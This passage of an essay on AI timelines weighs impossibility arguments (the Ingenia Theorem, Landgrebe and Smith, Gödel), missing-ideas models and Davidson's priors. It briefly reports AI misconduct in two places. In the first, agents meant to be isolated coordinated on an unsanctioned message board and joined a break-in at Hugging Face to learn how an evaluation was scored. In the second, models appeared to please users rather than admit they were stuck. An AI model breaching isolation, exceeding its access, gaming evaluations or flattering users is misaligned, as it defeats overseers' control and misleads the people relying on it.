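The most careful attempt to show that no route exists is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper accepts that thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that human-level AI is possible in principle. But it claims to prove that building it by machine learning would take more time and data than anyone could ever have.

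They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real company. Ingenia's data on human behaviour contain no errors, every learning method is available, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program definitely exists. The engineer's problem, AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- D is a source of examples, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b. A situation is a string of up to n bits.
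- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
- K is the maximum length of the program.
- The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would pass as human. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, since its probability of finding such a program can shrink in the same way.

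This is a very low bar. If a quarter of all possible behaviours would pass as human, situations are n = 100 bits long, and the margin is 1/n², the program only has to behave like a person 25.01% of the time.

The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the solver gets examples that pair a string x with a single bit y, along with a size limit k. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The two cases are so different that this sounds easy, but Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The argument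 then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it, and give the examples to M with K = k.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance", since M would almost certainly have found a good program if there were one.
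5. So M solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if some problems in NP have no fast method.

van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a mind. Nor, they argue, could engineers build the mind one ability at a time, because if the parts were easy to build and put together, the whole would be easy too.

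### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as n³. Everything slower is intractable, which covers a very wide range:

| Input size n | n³ steps | 2^√n steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁶ | about 1,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | about 3 × 10⁹ | about 10³⁰¹ |
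| 10,000 | 10¹² | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

The last two columns both count as intractable, although 2^√n is less than n³ when n is 100. "Intractable" describes how the required resources grow as n increases without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that Ingenia might manage "trivially simple situations", but say that situations of real human complexity would take astronomical resources. Since their theorem only proves intractability, it doesn't show how complex a situation must be before the resources required become impractical.

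The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have filled part of this gap. It was the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially, roughly as in the last column. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three statements is true". In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the hypothesis that their AI had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than n.

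The refutation does not undermine the Ingenia Theorem, because Hirahara never assumes the hypothesis, and a problem can be intractable even if some method solves it faster than 2ⁿ. (He contrasts his work with Rahul Ilango's earlier result about finding small circuits, which did assume the hypothesis and has lost that support.) But the refutation makes the word "astronomical" harder to defend, because NP-hardness alone is compatible with running times that grow far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

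The theorem assumes something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method. Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices, it must assume that some of these problems have no fast method even for a computer that can toss coins. Most experts believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either. In the 2026 blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a complexity theorist writes that they don't expect people, machines or both together to find a proof in their lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in a blog post of 25 November 2026 that a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far".

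### Whose behaviour the proof covers

Even if P ≠ NP, the theorem has a more basic problem. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the meaning of D changes partway through. D is at first a source of *human* behaviour, but in step 2 it becomes whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided a computer can generate the examples quickly. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on those other sources, so failing on them wouldn't show that it can't learn human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every source of examples. Computer scientists have known this, at least roughly, since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning.

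To show that the argument must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still goes through, which would mean that nobody could train a program to label the photographs, but a neural network did that well in 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no program can learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

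Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular case of satisfiability hard because satisfiability in general is hard. If every condition in the list mentions two statements instead of three, a computer can solve that case quickly. Showing that a particular case is hard requires examining it, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't done that for human behaviour.

Hirahara's hard cases show how much a source can differ from human behaviour. Suppose x has 1,000 bits, and y is 1 when an odd number of the bits at certain chosen positions are 1. Each example gives one equation about which positions were chosen, and a computer can solve a few thousand of these equations by ordinary elimination. The solution is a list of 1,000 bits that marks the chosen positions. Finding a rule that predicts y is therefore easy, as Hirahara says, but deciding whether a much shorter program could do the same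 job is hard.

An engineer who could use a program slightly longer than 1,000 bits wouldn't care about the answer. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which half of interrogators took for a person, is more than six billion times as long. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that Ingenia could buy more memory, and reply that this only produces a new problem with a larger K. For every K, some source of examples does defeat the learner, but the engineer wants to learn from one particular source, and buying memory doesn't make that harder.

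### Possible answers to Guerzhoy

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that D isn't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to generate its examples quickly. But this restriction is weak, because it still allows sources that don't resemble any human. For example, a source's "behaviour" could be a scrambled version of the situation, produced by the kind of function that cryptographers design to be impossible to reverse.

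A better answer starts from van Rooij and colleagues' claim that people can solve "arbitrary new problems". If people can carry out any algorithm, then a full record of human behaviour includes the results of very hard ones, and perhaps nobody could learn those from examples. Guerzhoy has two replies. First, people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and the method is much easier to learn if the data include the working. Second, if the data leave the working out, the task may no longer be a sensible one. For example, no program can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, truly random key, but other people can't predict them either, and nobody thinks those people are less intelligent as a result.

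Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour *can* be learned. Every learning method starts with a bias towards certain patterns, and perhaps nobody will ever find one that suits human behaviour. But children learn to act like people from a limited number of examples, so at least one suitable bias exists. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution found that bias and engineers would have to find it again. That reply moves the difficulty to evolution. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing human-level creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Giving up the claim of intractability seems easier than accepting either.

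The theorem's low bar also allows a comparison with real systems. van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing AI fails even Ingenia's standard of doing noticeably better than chance. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces. Even if 10⁵⁰ of them were replies a person might give, random typing would produce one about once in 10⁹³ attempts. Any program that usually writes sensible English beats that rate by an enormous margin, and GPT-5 did far more than that when it passed the Turing test.

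The authors expect this sort of evidence and reply that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't "testing it critically enough". They are right that careful tests have often exposed differences between models and people that casual tests missed. But the theorem is about failure to beat chance, which is a much stronger claim than a difference from people. A defender could say instead that the failure will appear for longer situations. That may be so, but then the theorem gives no reason to expect it at the lengths people deal with.

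The theorem also differs from most forecasts in its target. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)", as if the two went together, but AI-by-Learning tests only whether behaviour is human-like. A machine that instantly multiplied 100-digit numbers would fail that test because no person does so, and a system that reached high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would constantly fail in the same way.

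### Problems that people have already set up

Roitblat makes a more modest claim, that current and foreseeable models won't achieve general intelligence. He points to their reliance on human work, which he calls *anthropogenic debt*. People choose the problem, the training data, the network's layout, the measure of success and the prompt, and the machine only adjusts numbers until the measure improves. Roitblat compares this to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and then walks across it.

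One of his examples comes from Bongard problems. In each problem, the solver sees two groups of six drawings and must say what the first group has in common that the second lacks. The answer could be any visual idea. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a network on a million pictures made from 24 basic shapes. The network did fairly well, but only after he had replaced the open question with a choice of which of two new drawings belonged in a group.

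The Turing test results give Roitblat some support, since GPT-4.5 passed only when a person had written a character for it to play. He makes the same complaint about a 2024 study of medical diagnosis that compared doctors with a language model working alone. The researchers spent considerable time improving the model's prompt, while the doctors who used the model wrote their own prompts.

Roitblat also makes the testable prediction that current models can't solve a problem that requires an insight if nobody knows the answer, though they can repeat known insights from the web. He illustrates this kind of problem with a draughtboard that has lost two opposite corners, and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try every arrangement, but the insight is that each domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners are the same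 colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

That prediction has failed. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core algorithm of the company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. There was no answer on the web to copy, and many experts had believed no such algorithm existed.

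He also claims that models so dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control". In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation was scored. People had set up the evaluation but hadn't given the agents the break-in as a problem to solve.

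The argument is partly right. 3-SAT is about as well structured as a problem can be, and success at mathematics is only weak evidence about less structured tasks, such as deciding which questions are worth asking or what to do about a failing school. But people also rely on structure that they didn't create. Evolution shaped their brains, teachers chose their exercises, and most employees work on problems that somebody else gave them. A fair comparison would measure how much more structure an AI needs than a person in the same job gets. That amount can shrink gradually, so it is a reason to forecast a later date for human-level AI, but not to forecast that it will never arrive.

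### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, an entrepreneur and a philosopher, make the stronger claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that would let a computer do what the system does.
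3. Whatever runs on a computer is a mathematical model.
4. So no computer can have human intelligence.

The second premise rests on a contrast between the brain and simpler systems. An astronomer can predict where a planet will be because the same few equations continue to describe its motion. A brain constantly takes in energy and information and rebuilds itself as it learns, and the same words can affect it differently in a new setting. Landgrebe and Smith think this prevents both handwritten equations and machine learning from modelling the brain, because learning from examples only works if the examples represent what comes later, and no sample of a system that keeps changing can do that.

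In an endorsement of Landgrebe and Smith, the AI researcher Walid Saba calls this "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". The argument does describe a real limit. The atmosphere is also a complex system, and forecasters can't predict a particular day's weather months ahead because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow. Predicting exactly what one person will say next year is probably at least as hard.

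But the argument needs a further premise, that a computer can match a person's abilities only by modelling a person's brain. A weather simulation that can't predict next March's weather can still produce realistic storms. Similarly, an AI can do an accountant's job without predicting what any accountant would do. The argument is more relevant to brain emulation, though even there the aim is a copy that thinks like the original, which doesn't require it to have the same thoughts on the same day.

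Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to language and conclude that machines will not master human conversation. The Turing test results count against this if fifteen minutes of small talk is enough to show mastery, but Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that it isn't. The problem of representative samples is easier to test. If models could handle only situations like those in their training data, they should fail when asked for something new, but the 3-SAT method was new. Developers can also retrain models as the world changes. These points don't show that machines can cope with every change that people can, but they make a mathematical barrier look unlikely.

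### Gödel and no free lunch

Two older arguments start from undisputed theorems. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests dealing with philosophical arguments of this kind by looking first for a prediction about how AI will behave, and then for an assumption the argument's author left unstated.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds aren't machines. Any formal system that includes arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "this system can't prove G". If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas held that a person can see that G is true, while a machine that works by the system's rules can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce.

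Armstrong and Sotala derive a much weaker prediction, that advanced AI will have some trouble with self-reference and its programmers will have to deal with it. This is plausible. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, for example, can't consider a world that contains a copy of itself. The unstated assumption is that a real program behaves more like a perfect reasoner, which has drawn every conclusion that follows from its rules, than like a human being. People contradict themselves and carry on, and nobody has ever written down a Gödel sentence for a person to judge. Language models are similar. When a language model writes a proof for a computer to check, Gödel's theorem limits what the checker can accept, but the same limit applies to a human mathematician who uses that checker.

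The other argument comes from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. Suppose a program sees two bits and has to guess the third. If all eight possible three-bit sequences are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right exactly half the time. In 2008 Bruce Edmonds used such results to argue that there can be no universal intelligence, meaning one that does better than average in every circumstance.

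This appears to rule out general intelligence, but Armstrong and Sotala find that it predicts almost nothing. A program could still outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever meet, with that advantage offset by poor performance in worlds that don't exist. The argument assumes that all possible worlds matter equally, and by that standard people wouldn't be generally intelligent either.

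### Exact definitions of the wrong problem

The no-free-lunch argument and the Ingenia Theorem go wrong in much the same way. Each uses an exact definition that covers every possible world, or every source of examples, because that generality makes a proof possible. But the human case is one particular source, and nobody knows how to describe it exactly. Guerzhoy thinks any repaired version of the theorem would need such a description. A sceptic could avoid this difficulty by leaving human-level AI vague, as most do, but would then have no precise claim to prove. Guerzhoy surveys sceptical arguments and finds that even those he can state precisely are far from proven, often because cognitive science can't yet supply the missing facts.

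Chess shows that a correct proof of difficulty can mislead forecasters even when everyone agrees on the rules. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, that perfect play on ever larger boards requires exponential time. Their proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture. Anyone who had used it to forecast that a computer couldn't beat the world champion would have been wrong, because Deep Blue did so in 1997 with imperfect play on the standard eight-by-eight board.

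## Missing ideas and how they widen a forecast

Even if a route to human-level AI exists, it may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought so. In slides for a March 2004 talk, he wrote that people would certainly build human-level AI one day, and he answered the question of when with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004).

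McCarthy did not expect human-level AI to come just from computers a thousand times faster, more entries in Cyc (a database of common-sense facts that people write in formal logic) or bigger neural networks. "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas," he wrote, and he doubted that his own ideas would be enough either.

One of McCarthy's examples shows why he found the problem so hard. A physics student has to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But the student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. There is no limit to the facts that might be useful, so a programmer can't supply them all in advance. McCarthy wanted a program that could take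 in a new fact without a person having to redesign it.

Language models can now use what a user tells them in ordinary English, at least within a conversation. They are far bigger than any neural network that existed in 2004, which counts against McCarthy's dismissal of size. But they also use later ideas, such as the transformer, a network design from 2017, so he was right that more of the same methods would not be enough. He also allowed that a system that learned or evolved might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how.

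### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala write that people might arrive at AI through *grind*, which is a lot of hard work and money, or through *insight*, which is a new and unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. Project managers often estimate well how long a project will take, as long as they aren't working on it themselves. Release dates for video games tend to be optimistic but are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is an extreme case of predictable grind because it averages the efforts of a huge number of engineers.

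Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. Anyone who did could have taken the problem's age as a hint that it wouldn't be solved soon, but would have needed much wider error bars than a project manager does.

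Forecasting AI is even harder than forecasting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is at least a clearly stated problem. Nobody has stated the insights AI is missing, so nobody can count them or check how many people are working on each. McCarthy took a similar view in the abstract of a 2000 lecture, where he predicted that people just starting their careers would probably be the ones to formulate the remaining problems precisely and solve them.

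The outlook would be better if any one of several different insights could lead to AI on its own. Armstrong and Sotala mention this possibility but think a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it.

Armstrong and Sotala don't conclude that forecasts based on grind are more trustworthy, because such a forecast is only as good as the argument that grind is enough, and many forecasts leave that argument out. One common type, which they call "Moore's law hence AI", predicts human-level AI for the year when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. They thought whole brain emulation was one of the few routes with a convincing case that only grind remained. Supporters of prosaic AI now make the same claim about neural networks, with much better evidence than anyone had in 2012.

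### A philosophical idea

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that what is missing is philosophy. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shortened form, Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate anything that obeys the laws of physics, including a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. His explanation goes roughly like this:

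1. People differ from apes and from ordinary programs in that they create new explanations.
2. They do this by guessing and then looking for mistakes in their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. They don't extract explanations from experience.
3. Programmers can't build this ability until they understand what it is.
4. Few people in the field know Popper's theory, and nobody understands it well enough to turn it into a program.
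5. So philosophical progress has to come before AGI.

Deutsch compared building a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas with treating infectious diseases by balancing the body's humours. Since then, companies have built this kind of machine by training language models on text and rewards, and one of those models found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. That result suggests the method is less misguided than Deutsch thought. Premise 3 also looks doubtful, because evolution, which involves no understanding, produced people who create explanations.

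Deutsch's answer, from a talk that Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, is that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If that is right, even a very impressive algorithm is no evidence of how close AGI is. But then it would be hard to name any achievement, short of AGI itself, that could show Deutsch was wrong.

He was surprisingly open to an early date. He argued that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must be in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore found it plausible that "just a single idea" was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. But the two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which leaves room for more than one idea. The comparison also leaves out what apes already had, which an engineer may have to build too.

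### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

A more recent version of the argument is about language models in particular. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025, argues against the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Demski gave about a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, meaning a system that could do almost anything better than people. Benson-Tilsen gave less than 4% to the possibility that what the AI companies were doing would produce it by then, and argued as follows:

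1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by default. So before looking at the evidence, we should expect general intelligence to be a long way off.
3. There isn't strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we should be fairly uncertain, though somewhat more inclined towards early dates than before.
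5. A forecaster who is this uncertain should spread the probability over a long period.

Benson-Tilsen supports step 3 with three shortcomings of the models of the time. The models did badly at truly novel tasks, and they needed far more data than a person to learn the same thing. They also generalised oddly, since a person with the same knowledge could do many things that they couldn't. A child, for example, works out for itself what a chair is and then attaches the word "chair" to the idea, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks a language model mostly copies the idea from people who already have it.

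The obvious objection is that the models do many things that used to require intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replies that people raised their opinion of the models in response, but should also have lowered their opinion of how much intelligence the tasks require. That happened with chess. People assumed that a good chess player had to be able to think, until Deep Blue won mostly by searching through moves.

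Demski agreed with much of this description but disagreed with the conclusion, partly because of step 2. A similar argument would "show" that bridges are a long way off, even though a bridge is much more likely to be found where people are trying to build one. Step 2 depends on how hard the ideas are to find, and Benson-Tilsen and Demski had very different estimates of that.

Demski's main evidence was that the companies had already changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. A model that only imitates text can't be expected to do much better than the people who wrote it. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human judgements of the model's answers, which raised the limit to whatever people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems, where the model tries long chains of reasoning and learns from the ones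 that work. The limit is then whatever a computer can check, which in some subjects is well above human performance.

An audience member at an earlier live debate compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a fix for each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that this matters a great deal for the safety of a very powerful AI, where missing even one could be fatal. Researchers who are only trying to make AI more capable, Demski argued, can fail and try again as often as necessary. Demski added that models need not be good at everything before they start fixing the shortcomings themselves by doing AI research.

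Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up research but doubted that it would make the relevant part much more than twice as fast. On this view, most scientists never have the kind of idea that is important, and a company that works three times as fast on something else gets no closer to one.

They also disagreed about data. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. The best entries reached the level of GPT-2, from 2019. Benson-Tilsen thought this proved little, because GPT-2 was far worse than the models of 2025. Demski thought it was impressive for such small budgets, and took it as a sign that companies use enormous amounts of data because that is the easiest way to improve their models, not because they have to.

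Other critics have replied that new concepts are less important than Benson-Tilsen thinks. Few people invent a concept that others adopt, so an AI that was merely very good at using existing concepts might be able to do most jobs, including AI research. Another objection is that laborious work can produce insight. Researchers have ideas they can't test because the experiments would cost too much, and cheaper computing would let them find out which ones work.

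Armstrong and Sotala's distinction works best when ideas come from thinking alone, as they usually have in mathematics. In machine learning, many ideas come from trying things, and how many things people can try depends on money and hardware. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict the rate of insight moderately well without knowing what the insights will be.

### What researchers say is missing

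Most AI researchers seem to agree with Benson-Tilsen that something is missing. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, who had surveyed 475 people in the field. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

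We can infer less about dates from this figure than it seems. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes scaling as adding more computing power and data to current models, but companies also change the models. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years, because they think one more idea would be enough and hundreds of people are looking for it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a larger group of researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If the two groups think alike, many of those who say ideas are missing must also expect people to find them within a few decades.

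The panel was more specific about the gaps. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning (continuing to learn after training), a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning, and an understanding of the physical world. Some researchers call the last two a *world model*. Benson-Tilsen's list adds originality and *sample efficiency*, which is how much a system learns from each example.

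Some of these items are now out of date, most clearly originality. In 2025 Demski reported that models trying to prove a new theorem usually produced a convincing proof with a basic mistake, often assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made the same kinds of mistakes, but the mistakes were harder to spot. Demski guessed that the models could reason properly but had learned to please the user instead of admitting they were stuck. The 3-SAT algorithm suggests this guess was right. Benson-Tilsen could still say that a new method for an old problem isn't a new concept, and that scientists regularly come up with both.

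Long-term planning has also improved. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours. That is far short of planning a year's work, but it is hard to call it an inability to plan.

Neither result is much evidence about the other items. A mathematician who forgot everything each night could still prove a theorem in an afternoon, so a proof is no evidence of continual learning or a lasting memory. It isn't evidence of sample efficiency either, since a model may have had to read thousands of times more than a person would to reach that level. These gaps may be real, but they may not matter much if notes can replace memory and there is enough data that models don't need to learn efficiently.

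Demski had a more general worry about lists of this kind, which is that people tend to pick whatever AI hasn't done yet, call it fundamental, and pick something else once AI does it. That is a fair complaint about some sceptics, but it doesn't prove that the current list is wrong.

### Problems that grow as people solve them

The lists may change because people learn more about the problem, which is a better reason than stubbornness. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, argues that people can't see the whole of some problems until they have solved parts of them, with self-driving cars as its main example. A car has to stay in its lane before it can go far enough to meet windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to meet many fire engines. Few people expected pedestrians to disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets,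 or a car to drive into a building site and get stuck in wet concrete. By 2023 the cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but the amount of work left still seemed to be growing.

The same thing happened with cancer. Researchers found drugs that killed cancer cells, then discovered that a drug often worked for one patient and failed for another, because cancer is many diseases. They also had to spare healthy cells, get drugs into the middle of solid tumours, and deal with tumours that evolved resistance. Treatment has improved a lot in the past fifty years, but the problem also looks much bigger than it did then.

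If human-level AI is like this, forecasts based on the gaps people can see will usually be too early. The essay's author expected AGI to take decades. But the argument has a limit, because problems don't grow forever. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a *Fortune* article from November 2026, reports that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That same month, the company paused its driverless freeway rides after several cars entered an area closed for construction. Driverless cars came later than expected and evidently still have trouble with construction sites, but they are now in use.

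However, the essay also says that particular tasks often turn out to need less intelligence than people expected. A forecaster who cares about jobs may therefore see large effects before anyone has found all the missing ideas.

### A simple model of waiting for ideas

An invented model shows how missing ideas affect a forecast. Suppose that human-level AI needs k more ideas, that people find them one after another, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. If T is the wait until the last one, then

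P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k ideas have arrived by time t. The waiting time until the kth idea follows a gamma distribution. The table uses λ = 0.2, which means one idea every five years on average.

| Missing ideas | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
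| 1 | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |
| 5 | 12 years | 23 years | 40 years |
| 20 | 73 years | 98 years | 130 years |
| 1, 5 or 20, each equally likely | 1.8 years | 24 years | 110 years |
| 1 visible now, but each idea has an 80% chance of revealing another | 2.6 years | 17 years | 58 years |

In the first three rows, needing more ideas makes the forecast later and the range wider in years, but narrower relative to the wait. With one missing idea, the 90% date is 22 times as far away as the 10% date. With twenty, it is less than twice as far away, because short and long waits tend to cancel out. A forecaster who somehow knew that twenty ideas were missing, and how fast they would come, could say quite confidently that AI wouldn't arrive for several decades.

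The fourth row describes a forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing. The median is almost the same as for five ideas, but the 80% range grows from 28 years to about 108. It widens at both ends because the forecaster gives a one-in-three chance that only one idea is missing and a one-in-three chance that twenty are. Here the uncertainty makes early dates more likely, although sceptics sometimes use this kind of uncertainty as a reason to dismiss them. Someone who is sure that five ideas are missing gives almost no chance of human-level AI in the next two years, while the unsure forecaster gives about 11%.

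The fifth row is a version of *The AI Progress Paradox*. There is always exactly one known gap, so a forecaster who assumes the list of gaps is complete will always give a median of 3.5 years. The real median is 17 years, and it stays at 17 each time finding one idea reveals that another is missing. The forecaster will repeatedly guess too short a time, and could correct for this by noticing how often it happens.

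Other assumptions matter as much as the number of ideas. If five teams look for the five ideas at the same time, and each idea takes five years on average, the median wait falls from 23 years to about 10. If any one of the five would be enough, as in Armstrong and Sotala's hopeful case, the median falls to about eight months. If AI makes research three times as fast, every number in the table falls by two-thirds. This is why Demski and Benson-Tilsen could agree that ideas were missing but give such different dates.

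The rate can also go down. Demski thought that spending on computing couldn't keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2030, and that progress would slow sharply if that growth stopped. Demski therefore put a large share of the probability before 2030, with a long, thin tail after it. The model can't produce this shape with a constant rate.

### A forecast without a route

Choosing k and λ requires some idea of what is missing. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson asks what a forecaster should think without any such idea. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and receives only a yearly report of how many researchers and how much computing the field has, and whether AGI exists yet. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.

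Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The oldest method for such cases is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(N + 2) chance of success in the next trial after N failures. After 64 failed years, from 1957 to 2020, this makes the chance of AGI in the next year 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 about 20%. But the rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is not credible for a very ambitious research project.

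Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year:

1. Let the chance of success in the first year be 1/m. Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2.
2. After N failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + m).
3. The chance of failing for another n years in a row is (m − 1 + N)/(m − 1 + N + n).

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of failing in every one of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

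363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958.

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves the first numerator and the last denominator. So the chance of success by the end of 2036 is about 4%.

The 64 years of failure hardly change this result, since they lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The forecaster already expected a long wait, so the failures are weak evidence. Sceptics often point out that AI researchers have tried and failed since the 1950s. By Davidson's calculation, this is a reason to give AGI by 2036 a probability of no more than about 15%, but anyone who goes far below 5% must have another reason, such as thinking from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

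### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-year chance matters more than anything else in the method, and Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He gave the most weight to the comparison with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. Examples in a summary by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the work, include the atomic bomb, which physicists had built by 1945 although they didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and the Moon landing, which came less than seventy years after the first aeroplanes. Since projects like these sometimes succeed within decades, Davidson wanted to give AGI at least a 5% chance in its first fifty years, which requires a first-year chance of at least about 1/1,000.

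Davidson admits that these examples are all successes. A list that included fusion power would be less encouraging. Davidson counts only two technologies that transformed work and society, farming and the Industrial Revolution, and a comparison with them suggests an upper limit of about 1/100. The figure of 1/300 lies between the lower and upper limits. Using the lower limit instead reduces the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 4% to 1.5%, and using the upper limit raises it to 9%.

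Davidson also compared developing AGI to proving famous mathematical conjectures, in case AGI depends on one deep insight. This comparison gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 25% chance by 2100. It is the closest of Davidson's comparisons to McCarthy's and Deutsch's picture of AI, but Davidson gave it the least weight because proving a conjecture didn't seem much like developing AGI.

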